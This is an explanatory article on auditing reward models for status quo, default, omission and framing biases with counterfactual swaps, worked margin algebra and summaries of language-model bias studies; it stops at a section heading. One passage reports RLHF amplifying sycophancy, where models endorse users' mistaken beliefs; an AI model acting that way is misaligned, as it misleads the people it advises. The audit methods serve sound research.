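# Auditing reward models for default and framing effects with counterfactual swaps

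## How could a reward model learn to favour the current state of affairs?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to predict how much people would like that response. Developers train it on preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, or a language model standing in for one, preferred. They then use its scores to train or select another language model, called the policy, which answers the public. One of the best-documented biases in human judgment is a preference for whatever is already in place. If raters have this bias, the reward model may learn to score "leave things as they are" above "change them" for that reason alone, and the policy may end up giving that advice. Auditors test for this bias with counterfactual swaps, which are pairs of test items that differ in only one feature, such as which of two options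 the prompt calls the current one.

### From comparisons to scores to behaviour

Someone, usually a paid rater, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Only the choice is recorded, not the reason for it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a reward model can therefore reproduce raters' undesirable tendencies without anyone seeing what drives them.

To turn a pile of picks into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin, and the formula turns it into a probability with the logistic function:

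P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

If A scores 3.5 and B scores 2.5, the margin is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Scores of 103.5 and 102.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference enters the formula. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that comparisons therefore fix the rewards only up to an added constant. That constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so it is unsafe to compare raw scores across two differently worded prompts. Comparing margins avoids this problem because the constant cancels out.

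*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard loss for each pair of responses as log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which training tries to minimise. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score the same, 0.31 when the chosen one leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Each recorded choice therefore pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. When raters disagree about responses A and B, these pushes balance when the gap between the scores gives a predicted probability of choosing A equal to the share of raters who chose it. The loss is calculated the same way whether raters chose a response on merit or out of habit.

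The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a penalty of strength λ, the ideal outcome has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward / λ)

Best-of-N, an alternative that takes less compute, samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still includes an RLHF stage that uses a public reward model. Some developers avoid reward models altogether. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training only on tasks where a program can check the answer, to avoid the noise of a reward model. This approach doesn't extend to questions such as whether someone should keep a pension plan, because no program can check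 the answer.

### Default, status quo, omission, framing

A default is the option that takes effect if nobody acts. It is a feature of the rules rather than a bias, but it strongly affects what people do. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American workplace pension with automatic enrolment. Many employees hired under it kept both the contribution rate and the fund that the company had set, even though few earlier employees had picked that combination. Employees kept the defaults partly out of inertia and partly because they took them as investment advice, which can be reasonable.

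Status quo bias means favouring an option because it is the current state, more than its merits justify. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) asked students to choose how to invest an inheritance. Some read a neutral list of investments, while others read that the money was already in one of them. Across a series of such problems, students chose an option more often when it was described as the current one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolate that if two candidates would split the vote evenly as newcomers, one of them would win 59 to 41 as the incumbent. They also report a survey of members of a large teachers' pension scheme, only 28% of whom had ever changed how they divided their contributions between bonds and shares.

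People may stick with a choice because they like it, so sticking with it does not prove bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore compared long-standing members of Harvard's health plans with new members, who had no current plan to stick with. Among employees aged 21 to 31, 27.4% of long-standing members were in the incumbent plan, compared with 6.4% of new members.

Omission bias means judging harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. For example, an investor who sold a share just before it rose seems to have made a worse mistake than one who never bought it. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people always rated acts with the worse outcome below omissions with the same outcome. Since keeping what you have usually takes no action, this bias is easy to mistake for status quo bias. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission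 bias*, separated the two with stories in which change happens unless someone objects. Frank lets his investment manager switch his shares, while Henry objects and keeps his own. Each ends up $1,200 worse off than he might have been. Subjects mostly expected Henry to feel worse, although he had preserved the status quo.

In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron separately varied which option was current and which required action. When subjects changed their choice because a different option required action, the change favoured inaction 72% of the time on average. When they changed it because a different option was current, the change favoured the current option 51% of the time, about what chance would give. They concluded that at least part of the status quo bias found in other studies is omission bias.

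A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) recall an example from the psychology literature in which people choose between two holidays. One is an exciting trip with many attractions and many drawbacks, and the other is a plain local break. People tend to pick the exciting trip both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. A framing effect can occur without a current option, although the wording can imply one. For example, "losing" £200 a year implies that you had the £200 to begin with.

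### One comparison, from click to advice

Suppose a user writes: "I'm in my employer's current pension plan. A new one has lower fees but a shorter record. Should I give up what I have?" Response A recommends keeping the plan and response B recommends switching. The two are equally good, so unbiased raters would split evenly. Keeping the plan is the status quo, the default and the option that requires no action, and the phrase "give up what I have" presents switching as a loss.

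Bias towards the current state of affairs can enter the comparison before the rater sees it. The words "give up" in the prompt already introduce it. The responses can also contain it, because a language model trained on human text wrote them, and *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes that text as full of human cognitive biases. If the model argues more fluently for staying, the rater may prefer A because it is better written.

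Then the rater clicks on A. Perhaps the rater is attached to existing arrangements, or dislikes the thought of recommending a switch that goes wrong. Perhaps the rater has a perfectly good reason, such as the new plan's short record. The data look the same in each case. (The click is also less solid than it looks: when Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped raters' choices, 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.)

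Rater errors that go in both directions average out over many labels, but a bias that raters share does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows this with illustrative numbers for a different suspected bias, the effect of stress on raters, and the same numbers can be used here. Suppose one judgment in five comes from a rater affected by the bias, and the bias raises the chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points. The pooled probability of choosing A then rises from 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 0.53 more precise but does not bring it back toward 0.50.

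An exact fit turns that 0.53 into a margin of log(0.53 / 0.47), or 0.12, in favour of staying. The model could associate that margin with the phrase "your current plan", a cautious tone, or the kind of plan the user happened to have. Reward models can rely on incidental features far more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), the features under study correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and at −0.12 with human ones. A preference for the current state of affairs could also come from pretraining rather than from raters. A reward model starts out as a base model, an already trained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the base model's leanings can outlast preference training.

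Optimisation can turn a small margin into a large change in behaviour. Under the formula for the ideal policy, an extra margin of 0.12 multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.12/λ). With λ at 0.1, the factor is 3.3, so a policy that began evenly split would recommend staying about 77% of the time. With λ at 0.05, it would do so about 92% of the time. These figures assume that every "stay" response has the same edge over every "switch" response and that training reaches the ideal policy, which real training only approximates.

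Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem covers any trait of a response, including "recommends staying". Under light optimisation, the change in how often the trait appears is roughly

(1/λ) × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where p is the trait's frequency in the starting policy. The push is therefore strongest where the starting policy is undecided and close to nil where it already gives the same answer every time. Averages also matter more than counts of wins, so a few crushing defeats for "stay" can outweigh many narrow victories.

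In experiments with public reward models, agreeing with the user's error earned a higher average reward than correcting it on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The theorem applies to pension advice as it stands, but the 30–40% figure does not, because it measures agreement with a user's error. A pull toward the status quo could be much weaker or stronger.

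### Two kinds of inherited anchor

An inherited anchor is a reference state that a reward model favours because its training data or base model favoured it. Psychologists also use "anchoring" for a different effect, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards it. A reward model can favour the reference state because it is labelled as current or because of its content.

Suppose the user holds a traditional guaranteed plan, and the reward model favours it over an index fund. An auditor can then swap the two products in the prompt, so that the user holds the index fund. If the reward model now favours the index fund, the anchor is label-driven, meaning that it follows the word "current". If the reward model still favours the guaranteed plan, the anchor may be content-driven, meaning that it is tied to something familiar from the training text, whatever the user owns. A single reward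 model could have both kinds of anchor.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity alone can raise a reward model's score. Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every item in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" On that question, all ten models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. Common words also tend to be cheerful, and after the researchers controlled for this, the link held in only two of the ten models, though it held in eight when the question asked for the worst thing. They compare the pattern to the human "mere-exposure effect", a liking for things one has encountered often, and suspect that it carries over from the base model. One-word answers are very different from financial advice, so this evidence only makes a content-driven anchor plausible.

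A label-driven anchor is easier to call a fault than a steady preference for the guaranteed plan, which might just mean that the guaranteed plan is better. Changing which plan is labelled current makes neither plan better or worse, provided the prompt rules out switching costs. Samuelson and Zeckhauser did this by telling subjects that taxes and commissions were insignificant.

### Why accuracy tests miss both

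The usual test of a reward model is accuracy. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a chosen and a rejected response to each prompt and counts the reward model as correct when it scores the chosen one higher, so guessing gets 50%. The accuracy score therefore depends on who chose the responses. *DualEval* (2026), for example, uses human users' preferences as the answer key, and two reward models matched them on 74% and 60% of 376 general prompts.

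If such a test used a thousand evenly matched pension questions and an answer key from raters with the lean described above, the key would mark "stay" as correct about 530 times. A reward model that always prefers staying would then score about 53%, compared with about 50% for one that picks at random, only because it shares the raters' bias.

Malik and colleagues acknowledge that answer keys based on preferences are subjective, and they base much of their benchmark on more objective checks. For instance, programs check whether a response followed an instruction, and the researchers verified the mathematics items by hand. This keeps raters' preferences out of those keys, but it works only for questions with checkable answers.

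Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of a margin. A pair in which "stay" scores 1.12 higher counts the same as one in which it scores 1.00 higher. Wu trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed, and reversing 10% of them at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the smaller of two models, reversing about 16% halved the average margin, while accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% reversed. Random reversals differ from a systematic preference for "stay", but a measure this insensitive to bad labels is unlikely to reveal a shift of 0.12.

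An ordinary test item also appears only once, so there is nothing to compare its margin with. Three audits supply a comparison. In a label swap, the auditor changes only which option the prompt calls current and checks whether the margin follows the label. In a gain–loss reversal, the auditor describes the same outcomes once as gains and once as losses and checks whether the margin changes. In the reversal test, the auditor has the reward model score both an increase and a decrease in some quantity, such as a 5% contribution rate. If both score worse than no change, the auditor looks for a reason why the current rate should be the best one.

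## How does swapping which option is current reveal a default effect?

Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared a neutral version of each problem with versions that had a current option, and they varied which option was current. According to *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), 486 students took part, and the evidence of bias was strong in scenarios about budgets, investment portfolios and college jobs.

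In the budget scenario, a highway safety commission divides its money between research on safer cars and research on safer roads. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) reproduce the wording in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. The four options are 70% for cars and 30% for roads, 60/40, 50/50 and 30/70. When 60/40 is current, choosing it means voting to "maintain present budget amounts for the programs", and 70/30 is a proposal to move 10% of the budget from roads to cars. When 50/50 is current, 60/40 becomes a proposal for change, although it would still divide the money the same way.

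If most people keep a 60/40 split, they may do so because it is a good split. But if more people choose 60/40 when it is the current split than when 50/50 is, its merits can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases.

The same swap works on a reward model, in one respect better than on people. Horton and colleagues point out that a language model doesn't remember earlier versions unless the experimenter supplies them, so the experimenter can test a single model on every version. A person who saw the same budget question four times would probably guess the experiment's purpose.

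### From four scores to a default effect

Take the pension swap again, with the guaranteed plan as plan A and the index fund as plan B. One prompt says that the user is in plan A, and the other says that the user is in plan B. The auditor writes one response recommending A and one recommending B, and uses exactly the same words under both prompts. The reward model then gives four scores. These are invented:

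| | Response recommending A | Response recommending B | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is in plan A | 3.0 | 1.6 | m1 = 1.4 |
| User is in plan B | 4.1 | 4.7 | m2 = −0.6 |

Raw scores can't be compared down a column, because each row uses a different prompt and Bradley-Terry training leaves a constant free for each prompt. The score of the response recommending A rises from 3.0 to 4.1 when A stops being current, but that rise may come only from a difference in that constant, so it doesn't by itself show a bias against the status quo.

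The margins don't contain that constant, and they point the other way. Plan A leads by 1.4 when it is current and trails by 0.6 when it isn't. Suppose the label "current" adds the same amount to whichever plan carries it. Then:

m1 = merits + default effect

m2 = merits − default effect

Subtracting one line from the other isolates the default effect, and adding them isolates the merits:

default effect = (m1 − m2) / 2 = (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.0

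merits = (m1 + m2) / 2 = (1.4 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.4

This reward model mildly favors plan A and more strongly favors whichever plan the user already has. It predicts that about 80% of raters would pick A when A is current, and about 35% when B is current.

The 0.4 attributed to "merits" includes every effect that stays the same when the "current" label moves to the other option, so it would also include any anchoring caused by an option's content. The default effect of 1.0 measures only the anchoring caused by the label.

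A cruder audit counts how often the preferred option changes. In the example, it changes from A to B only because the default effect (1.0) is bigger than the merits (0.4). If the merits were 1.5, the margins would be 2.5 and 0.5. Plan A would win both times and no flip would be counted, even though the label would move the margin by just as much. If every item in a set had a default effect of 1.0 and the merits were spread evenly between −4 and 4, the choice would flip in only a quarter of the items.

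Probabilities have a milder form of the same problem. With merits of 0.4, the default effect of 1.0 moves the predicted share choosing A by 45 percentage points. With merits of 4, it moves that share by only 4 points, from 95% to 99%, because the share is already close to 100%. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found this pattern in ten language models' answers to moral dilemmas. When a model strongly favored one option, two opposite wordings of a question produced nearly the same choice, so the bias seemed to vanish. When the model was near a tie, the two wordings produced very different choices. Huang had to fit a curve to recover the underlying bias from the answers. An auditor of a reward model can skip that step because the model outputs its scores directly.

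### What a neutral version adds

The two-version formula assumes that being current helps plans A and B equally. A third prompt, with neither plan current, tests that assumption. Suppose the margin under this neutral prompt is 0.9. Becoming current then lifts plan A, the guaranteed plan, by 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, and plan B, the index fund, by 0.9 − (−0.6) = 1.5. The average is still 1.0, as the two-version formula found, but the label helps the index fund three times as much as the guaranteed plan. The estimate of the merits also changes, from 0.4 to 0.9, because the earlier figure was too low by half the difference between the two lifts.

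A neutral version can also stand in for a missing swap. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, A and B, with the same average payout but more risk in B. In the neutral version, 66% chose A. When B was the default, 37% did. The margin therefore fell from 0.66 to −0.53, a pull of 1.2 toward B. The version with a default also included a decoy, an inferior option meant to make A look better, but it doesn't seem to have helped A. The pull toward A can't be estimated because A was never the default, and the pull toward B can be estimated only because there was a neutral version.

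A neutral prompt can describe a new employee who has to pick one of the two plans before starting work, so that neither plan is current and the employee can't avoid choosing. Simply deleting the sentence about the user's current plan works less well, because the reward model may then score responses as if the user had no pension, and doing nothing would mean going without one.

### Swaps on models that answer questions

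Horton and colleagues ran the budget question on five language models that newer ones have since replaced. They created 24 simulated respondents by combining 12 opinions about car and road safety with owning or not owning a car. Each respondent answered several times with each of the four splits as the current one, giving 6,999 recorded choices. Because every split was the status quo in some trials, a general preference for one of them can't be mistaken for a status quo effect.

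They then fitted a logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. It gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The coefficient on "this option is current" is the amount that the label adds to an option's score, which is the same quantity as the default effect above. It was 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.91 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.76 for DeepSeek, 0.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.32 for GPT-4o. Without the label, four equal options would each get 25% of the choices. A coefficient of 0.93 raises the current option's share to 46%, and 0.32 raises it to 31%.

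Splits further from the current one were also less popular, though whether a split was the current one explained the choices slightly better than distance did. It is uncertain how far these results generalise, because the 1988 experiment is famous and Horton and colleagues warn that language models can repeat published findings they have memorised.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, generated new items to avoid the famous wording. They tested 20 language models for 30 biases, using 200 management scenarios and five tests per scenario for each bias. The status quo test offers two options and marks one as the status quo, and a second version marks the other. The model answers on a seven-point scale, and the researchers count a bias when the model leans toward the marked option both times.

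Their results went the other way. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score for status quo bias was strongly negative, so the models tended to prefer change. GPT-4o scored −0.43, although it had leaned toward the status quo in the budget question. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, partly because the usual scoring formula divides the difference between the two answers by the larger answer. A two-point move from 6 to 4 therefore counts as 0.33, while one from 3 to 1 counts as 0.67. The formula can't explain the change of sign, though.

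Neither study shows what explains it. Perhaps a story about a manager considering an alternative suggests that something needs to change, whereas a question about a safety budget doesn't. The models in the management tests also reasoned freely before choosing, which may have contributed. Whatever the reason, a default effect measured on one set of prompts may not hold for another, so the results of a reward model audit that used only pension questions may not apply to other questions.

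### When the default is to do nothing

Somebody has to fill in an answer to the budget question whichever split is current. But when keeping the default takes no action, a preference for it may come from omission bias instead.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the first study used 13 moral dilemmas, 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, and 285 people from a representative American sample. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. A second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways, and a third used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. The models still leaned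 toward inaction. In the fourth study, a chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had the bias, but its base model didn't.

The clearest figures come from questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate if it does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. An auditor using only the versions that required action would have concluded that the models chose as people do.

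In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test on the same principle. They started with 680 morally ambiguous scenarios and had a language model rewrite each one as a pair with the same two outcomes but opposite defaults. This left 657 usable pairs. Another language model then answered each pair in the role of five moral philosophers: a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, a care ethicist and a contractualist. The researchers kept a pair only if each outcome was consistently backed by at least one philosopher. The resulting benchmark, OMIT, has 218 pairs.

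In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and badly injured it. A friend with you knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for your instruction, and the question is whether you will have the friend euthanize the deer. In the second version, the friend is about to euthanize it, and the question is whether you will stop the friend. If you do nothing, the deer remains alive and suffering in the first version but dies quickly in the second.

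The two questions allow four patterns of answers. Answering "yes" then "no" favors euthanasia both times, while "no" then "yes" favors keeping the deer alive both times. Both patterns are consistent, and Lee and colleagues don't treat either as a bias. Answering "no" to both counts as omission bias, since it means not intervening each time, even though the deer lives in one case and dies in the other. Answering "yes" to both means intervening each time and counts as action bias.

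These are the results for the eight models in the main test and five more in a supplementary one, as percentages of pairs:

| Model | Omission bias ("no" twice) | Action bias ("yes" twice) | Same outcome twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
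| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| *Supplementary test* | | | |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0 | 1.8 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

In the main test, omission bias ranged from 6.3% to 55.0% of pairs. Lee and colleagues compared models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and the larger model in each family had less omission bias.

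The first column can mislead on its own, because a model answering at random would answer "no" twice on 25% of pairs, which is more than most of the larger models did. It would also answer "yes" twice on 25%, so the gap between the two columns is more informative than either alone. By that measure, Gemma 3 12B leans heavily toward inaction, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o lean toward action. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, and they judge prompts meant to reduce omission bias partly by whether those prompts increase action bias instead.

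These percentages also count flips, so they have the weakness described earlier. A model gives a consistent pair of answers whenever its view of the merits outweighs the pull of the default, however strong that pull is. The results therefore depend heavily on which scenarios are selected. Across the eight main models, omission bias averaged about 30% on the 218 selected pairs, 17% on a random sample of all usable pairs, and 12% on a sample of the rejected pairs. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that their panel of philosophers finds scenarios that expose the bias. This fits the algebra, because scenarios that divide the philosophers are likely to have closely balanced merits, so even a modest default effect can flip the choice. But the default effect itself could be just as large in the rejected pairs.

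### A habit of saying "no"

Every OMIT question asks whether you will do something, so "no" always means doing nothing. A model that answers "no" too often, whatever the question, would get the same result as a model that favours inaction. None of the paper's appendices separates these two explanations, though one checks whether longer or more harmful scenarios could account for the higher rates among the selected pairs.

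This worry is realistic because Cheung and colleagues found a bias toward "no" in the same models that favoured inaction. 404 Media illustrates the bias with two questions about a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call: "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" The default is the same in both questions, and only the wording changes. Answering "no" to both means staying on the call in the first case and leaving it in the second, so a preference for inaction can't produce that pattern. In the Reddit dilemmas, reversing the question this way produced a gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models.

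Huang found a strong bias toward "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, a model that Lee and colleagues also tested. Huang's questions asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, and the order of the printed answers varied. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, the model had a bias of 0.70 toward the word "no" and a further 0.21 toward whichever answer came last. On OMIT, the same model said "no" twice on 17.9% of pairs and "yes" twice on 0.5%. A bias toward "no" could explain that imbalance, but it's impossible to say how much of it, because Huang used different dilemmas and some of this model's answers were unusable.

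The remedy is to vary the default and the wording of the question separately. For the deer, that gives four questions. The last column gives invented margins of euthanasia over keeping the deer alive, worked out from the model's chance of choosing each outcome:

| If you do nothing | Question | "No" means | Margin for euthanasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deer lives | Will you have your friend euthanize it? | Doing nothing | −1.0 |
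| The deer lives | Will you keep your friend waiting? | Acting | 0.8 |
| The deer dies | Will you stop your friend? | Doing nothing | 1.4 |
| The deer dies | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Acting | −0.4 |

OMIT contains only the questions about having the friend euthanize the deer and about stopping the friend. A model that always favours inaction answers "no" to both, as does a model that always answers "no". The two added questions distinguish these models, because the one that favours inaction answers "yes" to them.

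With OMIT's two questions alone, the default effect would appear to be (1.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.2. With all four, the auditor can average over the wording, which gives a margin of −0.1 when the deer lives by default and 0.5 when it dies by default. Half the difference is 0.3, which is the real default effect. The other 0.9 of the apparent effect comes from the pull toward "no". As a check, the average margin is 1.1 for the two questions where "no" leads to euthanasia (0.8 and 1.4) and −0.7 for the two where it doesn't (−1.0 and −0.4), and half the difference is 0.9.

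So in this example, three quarters of the apparent omission bias would come from a habit of saying "no". The real share is unknown for each model in the OMIT table.

### Running the swap on a reward model

All of these studies test language models that answer questions. As of December 2026, no published study appears to run a default swap on a reward model. A reward model could have a larger default effect than these chatbots, a smaller one or none. The results above don't show which, because a chatbot's answers also depend on its base model and the rest of its training.

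An auditor could adapt OMIT with small changes. The two versions of the deer story would remain as prompts, but each would end with an open question about what should happen instead of an instruction to answer yes or no. The two responses could be "The deer should be euthanized" and "The deer should be kept alive." Both describe outcomes, so they make sense under either prompt without rewording. Neither contains "yes" or "no", so a bias toward one of those words can't affect the result.

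Suppose the reward model gives these two responses 2.1 and 2.5 when the friend is waiting, and 3.6 and 1.8 when the friend is about to act. The margins for euthanasia are then −0.4 and 1.8. Half their difference is 1.1, which is the default effect, or the pull toward whatever will happen if you do nothing, and half their sum is 0.7, which is the preference for euthanasia. OMIT would score this as omission bias because the preferred outcome follows the default. If the preference for euthanasia were 1.5, the margins would be 0.4 and 2.6, and OMIT would score the answers as consistent even though the default effect would still be 1.1.

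Some of that effect might be reasonable. A friend who knows how to put down a deer and is getting ready to do it has presumably decided that the animal can't be saved, and a friend who is waiting may not have. Stopping someone halfway through is also socially awkward. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by excluding bosses, commanders and other superiors from the role, because a model might defer to their authority. A model can still take a knowledgeable friend's behavior as a sign of what is best, just as employees in Madrian and Shea's study treated the default pension fund as advice. The auditor could reduce this difference by saying in both versions that the friend has no opinion about what you should do.

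The deer and pension swaps also measure slightly different things. The deer is alive and injured in both versions, and only the outcome of doing nothing changes. In the pension swap, the user's current plan is also the one that requires no action. When Ritov and Baron separated these two factors in people, most of the effect came from a preference for inaction. An auditor could separate them for a reward model by adding that the employer is renewing all its pensions and that the user must sign a form for either plan. If the margin still shifts towards whichever plan is called "current", the reward model favours the current plan as such, and if it no longer does, the original effect came from favouring inaction.

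## How does reversing gains and losses reveal a framing effect?

A gain–loss reversal changes only the wording, whereas a default swap changes a fact about the user's situation, namely which option is the current one.

The two main designs are attribute framing and risky-choice framing. Attribute framing describes a single quantity in a flattering or unflattering way. For example, people tend to rate an operation more highly when they read that 90% of patients survive than when they read that 10% die. Risky-choice framing offers people a guaranteed outcome or a gamble, and tests whether the wording changes how much risk they will take. The classic example is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981).

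### The disease problem

The United States is preparing for a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody intervenes, and it can adopt one of two programmes. Tversky and Kahneman described the programmes to one group in terms of lives saved and to another in terms of deaths:

| Version | Certain programme | Gamble | Share choosing the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be saved | 72% of 152 people |
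| Losses | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will die | 22% of 155 people |

Each of the 600 people either lives or dies, so the number of deaths is always 600 minus the number saved. If exactly 200 people are saved, 400 die, so the two certain programmes are identical. The two gambles are also identical, because in both, everyone lives with probability 1/3 and everyone dies with probability 2/3. This proof assumes that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean exactly 200, not "at least 200".

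On average the gamble also saves 200 people (1/3 × 600), so it's reasonable to prefer either programme. But no single attitude to risk can explain why most people chose certainty in one version and the gamble in the other.

Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula turns these percentages into margins. A reward model that fitted the answers exactly would have a margin for the certain programme of log(0.72 / 0.28) = 0.94 in the gains version and log(0.22 / 0.78) = −1.27 in the losses version. The framing effect is half the difference between these margins, or 1.1. Half their sum is −0.2, a slight preference for the gamble. So if raters judged advice the way these people made choices, a reward model could learn a large framing effect from them.

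### Framing the response

An auditor can put the frame in the response or in the prompt, and the two versions measure different things.

Suppose a user asks how dangerous an operation is. One response is "About 90% of patients survive it" and the other is "About 10% of patients die from it." Both answer the same prompt, so the auditor can compare their scores directly. If the scores are 2.9 and 1.7, the survival wording scores 1.2 higher, and the reward model predicts that 77% of raters would prefer it.

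That lead may come from the reward model giving higher scores to positive words, rather than from how good the operation sounds. If so, "survive" would score higher than "die" whatever is surviving or dying. This is the main confound in attribute framing, and to remove it the auditor needs a case where dying is the good outcome.

Weedkiller will do. "About 90% of the weeds die" and "About 10% of the weeds survive" describe the same result, but now the favourable description contains the word "die". Suppose the "survive" wording still leads here, but only by 0.2. Then:

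operation: word effect + framing effect = 1.2

weedkiller: word effect − framing effect = 0.2

Half the sum of the two leads is 0.7, which is the pull toward the word "survive", and half their difference is 0.5, which is the pull toward the favourable description. A reward model that responded only to positive words would have given "survive" the same lead in both cases.

The 0.5 may still include a bias toward bigger numbers, because the favourable description contains the bigger number in both cases (90 rather than 10). The auditor can correct for this by adding an operation that only 10% of patients survive and a weedkiller that kills only 10% of the weeds. In these cases the favourable description contains the smaller number, so averaging over all four cases cancels any bias toward bigger numbers.

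Even if the effect remains after these checks, it concerns the policy's wording more than its recommendations. A policy trained on this reward model would learn to quote survival rates instead of death rates, which a frightened patient might reasonably prefer. To find out whether the wording changes the advice, the auditor has to put the frame in the prompt.

### Framing the prompt

The disease problem suits this version well. One prompt describes the programmes in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths, and each asks which programme to adopt. The two responses are "Choose the programme with the certain result" and "Choose the programme with the uncertain result." They make sense under both prompts and mention neither saving nor dying. These scores are invented:

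| | Certain result | Uncertain result | Margin for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Deaths | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.4 |

As with the default swap, the auditor can compare only the margins, and the algebra is the same:

framing effect = (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6

preference for certainty = (0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.2

This reward model predicts that 69% of raters would prefer the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 40% when they read about deaths. The effect is positive because the model, like people, leans toward certainty for gains and toward the gamble for losses. If the margins for the two framings were swapped, the effect would be −0.6.

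A third prompt can show which wording is responsible by stating both how many people live and how many die in every outcome of both options. The certain programme, for example, becomes "200 people will live and 400 will die". Suppose the margin for certainty under this prompt is 0.7. Compared with that, mentioning only lives saved raises the margin by 0.1 and mentioning only deaths lowers it by 1.1, so nearly all of the framing effect comes from mentioning only deaths.

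Putting the frame in the prompt also mostly avoids the positive-word problem. The responses are identical under both prompts, so a general preference for positive words can't favour a response under one prompt but not the other. The problem returns if a response repeats the frame, for example "Choose the first programme, which will save 200 people."

This design also works without gambles. Suppose the user's current pension plan costs £200 a year more than the new one. The user can write "I'd gain £200 a year by switching" in one prompt and "I'm losing £200 a year by staying" in the other. If the margin for switching is 0.5 under the first prompt and 0.9 under the second, the loss wording has raised it by 0.4. The current plan is the same in both prompts, so a constant default effect would shift both margins equally and cancel out in the difference. An auditor can therefore measure the two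 effects separately, even when a prompt contains both.

### The best and worst things ever

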